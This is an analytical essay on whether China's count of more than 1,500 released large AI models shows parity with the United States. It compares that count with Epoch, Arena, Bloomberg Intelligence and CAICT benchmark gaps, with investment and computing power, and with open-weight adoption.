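The change began with small differences in wording. Xinhua's *China tops global AI model count, over 1,500 large models released* (2025) applied "tops" only to the model count, and the Hunan provincial government reposted the story on its website. China Daily also worked from a Xinhua report, but its headline replaced "AI model count" with "AI development". The Shanghai city government reposted China Daily's version. Abroad, Tech Edition's *China advances in artificial intelligence with over 1,500 models, WAIC reveals* (2025) also shifted the emphasis from the model count to AI development.

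| Outlet | Wording | Subject of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Xinhua | "tops global AI model count" | Number of models |
| Associated Press of Pakistan | "ranking first worldwide" | Number of models |
| Yicai Global | "leads the world" | Language models, in number or in general |
| China Daily | "tops global AI development" | AI in general |
| Tech Edition | "now leads in AI development" | AI in general |
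| Mexico Business News | "China's dominance in the AI sector" | AI in general |

None of these phrases states that Chinese models perform as well as American ones, though a reader could easily infer it. Yu Xiaohui, CAICT's president at the time, didn't claim this in his reported remarks either. According to CGTN, he spoke of rapid progress in base models and a promising mix of large companies and start-ups. The German broadcaster DW used the total more cautiously than most. It attributed the figure to Chinese state media, treated it as a sign of intense competition, and asked how many of the start-ups would ever make a profit.

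Claims of near parity in capability usually rest on evidence other than model counts. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) relied on Stanford's performance data. But Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026) used counts of each country's top models to show that the performance gap had narrowed, citing 61 American and 15 Chinese models in 2023, and 40 and 15 in 2024. For 2026, it instead cited a 2.7 percent difference in test results. The model counts can't show how that difference has changed.

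### From more models to equal capability

The argument for parity based on these counts is that China has released more large models than the United States, so it must have more developers and more activity, and its best models should therefore be as good as the American ones.

The premise about the number of models is probably right under CAICT's rules. A country with more models also has more activity of some kind, since someone had to make and release each one, but it doesn't necessarily have more developers. CAICT counts more than twice as many AI companies in the United States as in China.

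The inference from model counts to equal capability is the weakest part of the argument. Each serious attempt to build a leading model has some chance of success, so a country that makes more attempts should, other things being equal, end up with a better best model. But this holds only if the attempts are independent and of similar scale. Ten fine-tuned copies of one base model aren't independent, and a model built to predict the width of hot-rolled steel isn't an attempt to build a leading model. China could release another thousand hospital and factory models without changing the gap between its best model and the best American one.

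### The case for breadth

The count is more useful as a rough sign of how many capable teams a country has. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) argues that this number matters because the US frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. If one or two of them fail, China still has the others. Strong models can also come from unexpected places. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025. Within a year, they handled nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. The food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

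A wide range of models also gives customers more choice. Suneet Puri, who heads Tata Consultancy's business in China, told 吕 that few countries had developed so many powerful models of their own. Different developers can lead in different fields, as ByteDance has in video generation with Seedance.

Gul's argument is good, but it depends much more on the list of companies than on the total number of models. He names fifteen Chinese developers, about one for every hundred of the 1,509 models in CAICT's 2025 count. Even if the full list ran to several dozen, nearly all of those models would add nothing to his case. CAICT's finding that markedly fewer companies still develop base models also weakens the argument, though newcomers such as Xiaomi are still joining. A country with many developers also has to divide its scarce chips among them.

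### Epoch's seven months

Epoch AI compares the two countries with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Twenty points therefore represent about fourteen months of progress at the frontier.

For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score so far and finds the last date when the leading American model scored the same or lower. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap is the time between the two dates. Since 2023 it has averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. Every model at the frontier in that period was American, although Epoch credits Google DeepMind's models to both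 the United States and Britain.

These data run to December 2025, which allows a direct test of the count. When the 1,509 figure came out in late July 2025, Alibaba had just released a version of Qwen3 that scored 145.3. Grok 4, which the American company xAI had released earlier that month, scored 147.4, and the margins of error overlapped, so the two countries were fairly close. By December, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154.0, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 and no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3 from April. The gap therefore grew in the months after China took first place in the count, a change that can't be seen in a running total of releases.

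### Stanford's 2.7 percent

Stanford's 2026 AI Index seems to contradict Epoch. It says that the performance gap has "effectively closed" and that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). The figure behind this comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same question. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview by 2.7 percent.

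Arena turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players from their results. When two models are compared, the one that leads by *d* points should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes. At ratings of around 1,500, a lead of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, so voters would prefer the American model's answer slightly more often, about 56 percent of the time.

The percentage means little because it depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the lead to 1.6 percent without changing the predicted votes. Epoch's index has the same problem. In December 2025, it put Gemini 3 Pro only 6 percent ahead of Qwen3-Max, but the best Chinese model still hadn't passed an American model that was eight months old.

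The tests also differ. Any good model can answer many Arena questions well, and votes reflect style as well as correctness. Epoch's index includes difficult problems in mathematics and programming, where the best models stand out more. Any Chinese leads on Arena's overall leaderboard must have been brief, since the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, reported in mid-2026 that no Chinese model had taken and held first place there.

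### The gap in late 2026

Most measures showed a smaller gap in 2026. In an update that May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This is a fair substitute for a comparison between the two countries, because the leading open-weight models now come from China and the leading American models are closed. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as the gap between Qwen3-Max and Gemini 3 Pro in December. The lag may therefore have shortened because frontier models were improving faster, not because Chinese models had moved closer to them in ability. Epoch may also have calculated this lag differently from the earlier one.

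Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, tracks the AI gap between the US and China as a percentage. The gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the year before June 2026 and then fell to 6 percent, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It fell to about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The newspaper doesn't explain how Bloomberg Intelligence calculates the figure.

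A third measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, shows that a model can be only months behind and still score well below the leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched the 51-point score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 3.4 months later. By then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 60.

| Period | Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
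| 2023 to December 2025 | Best American and Chinese models, Epoch's index | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | Best closed and open-weight models, Epoch's index | 4 months on average, or 8 points | Epoch AI |
| March 2026 | Best American and Chinese models, Arena | 2.7% | Fudan University |
| June 2026 | American and Chinese models, Bloomberg Intelligence | 6% | ChinaTechNews |
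| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, Artificial Analysis | 3.4 months at its own level, 9 points from the top | yaroslavvb |
| September 2026 | American and Chinese models, Bloomberg Intelligence | About 3% | China Daily |

The size of the gap between US and Chinese models depends on when it is measured. It is narrowest just after a strong Chinese release, as it was when Bloomberg Intelligence arrived at 3 percent, and widens again when an American company responds. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observed that every four to six months a new open-weight model prompts talk that the gap has never been smaller.

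The measured gap between US and Chinese models also depends on the choice of tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Tests of longer tasks can show a wider gap. A commenter in the online discussion *How far behind are open models* cited a result from METR, which measures how long a task an AI can complete. The November 2025 version of Kimi K2 completed tasks of about an hour half the time, which matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet from nine months earlier.

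American models were still ahead in late 2026, though their lead is hard to state as a single number. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap was two or three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough and had since shrunk to two or three months. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could grow to as much as nine months, citing American export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's output.

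### CAICT's own tests

CAICT's own findings are evidence against reading its count as proof of parity. It runs a set of benchmarks called Fangsheng (方升), and in its January 2026 report it wrote that leading Chinese language models matched foreign ones on basic abilities but trailed clearly in reasoning, which it named as one of the main causes of the overall gap. This deserves some weight because CAICT has little reason to exaggerate a Chinese weakness. It also helps explain why Arena and Epoch's index differ, because Arena's everyday questions mostly test basic abilities, while the hard benchmarks in Epoch's index test reasoning.

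The same report gives reason to doubt size as a measure of ability. Moonshot, Alibaba and Ant Group all released models with about a trillion parameters in 2025, but CAICT saw no leap in ability comparable to that of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1.

Yu, who has since left the presidency of CAICT, gave a similar assessment in an interview that China Daily quoted in October 2026. He considered Chinese models broadly comparable in basic abilities and sometimes better at tasks in Chinese, but weaker at demanding reasoning and using software tools.

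### Money and computing power

The two countries are much further apart in resources than in model performance. CAICT put AI investment in the first half of 2025 at $38.1 billion in the United States and $3.67 billion in China, a ratio of more than ten to one. Stanford put US private AI investment for all of 2025 at $285.9 billion, more than 23 times China's.

Private investment figures leave out a lot of Chinese state money. Fudan University points to a footnote in Stanford's report that estimates Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI between 2000 and 2023, an average of about $8 billion a year. Adding that average to China's private total of roughly $12 billion would still leave the United States with about 14 times as much, although state spending was probably heavier in the later years.

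Company budgets show a similar difference. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, the China researcher Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's plan to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years with Microsoft's spending of about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

Much of this money buys computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but Epoch's national estimates also show a large US lead. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips.

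China had 40 percent of the models on CAICT's list and about a tenth of the computing power. The United States had fewer models but about seven times as much computing power as China. How much of that power goes into training is uncertain, because data centers also run finished models for users. Still, the comparison shows that the number of models a country has is a poor measure of the resources behind its best ones. It also makes the small performance gap more impressive, since Chinese developers have come within months of the frontier with far less hardware.

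### Where Chinese models lead

China's strongest claim to leadership is in open-weight models. The German think tank MERICS explains in *Artificial Intelligence* that Western companies make the best language models but keep them closed, which has left open models largely to Chinese developers. According to CAICT, users worldwide had downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times by December 2025. The ministry official who gave the same round figure in July 2026 was citing a threshold the models had passed at least seven months earlier.

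In their best month, Chinese models made up 17.1 percent of downloads worldwide, a more modest share than the total suggests. Downloads are an imprecise measure of use, because one company's servers may fetch the same model many times, while a single copy can serve thousands of people. The 60 percent share of new fine-tuned models that build on Chinese ones is better evidence of influence, because developers had to choose a base model and do some work on it.

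Traffic on OpenRouter favors China more heavily. China Daily's *Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (2026) reported that Chinese models processed 62.2 trillion tokens there in the last full week of September, against 14.2 trillion for American models, and had led for 22 weeks. As with the model count, the headline presented a narrow measure as a global one. OpenRouter is a single marketplace, and its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or buy access directly from a developer. By CAICT's figures, Google alone was processing 42 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, so two days of its traffic would exceed that week's OpenRouter total for both countries' models. Low prices also attract heavy users to such a marketplace, so the Chinese lead partly reflects value for money.

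Wide adoption could still matter more in the long run than a few months' lead in capability. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that cheap open models help Chinese companies put AI into factories, logistics and robots. That use produces real-world data, which helps improve the technology. China has a large base for this, with 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in Stanford's figures. CAICT found that production accounted for 25.9 percent of the industrial uses of large models it tracked, up from 18.8 percent. Many of the industry models that probably add to CAICT's worldwide count would be useful here, even though they don't affect who has the most capable model.
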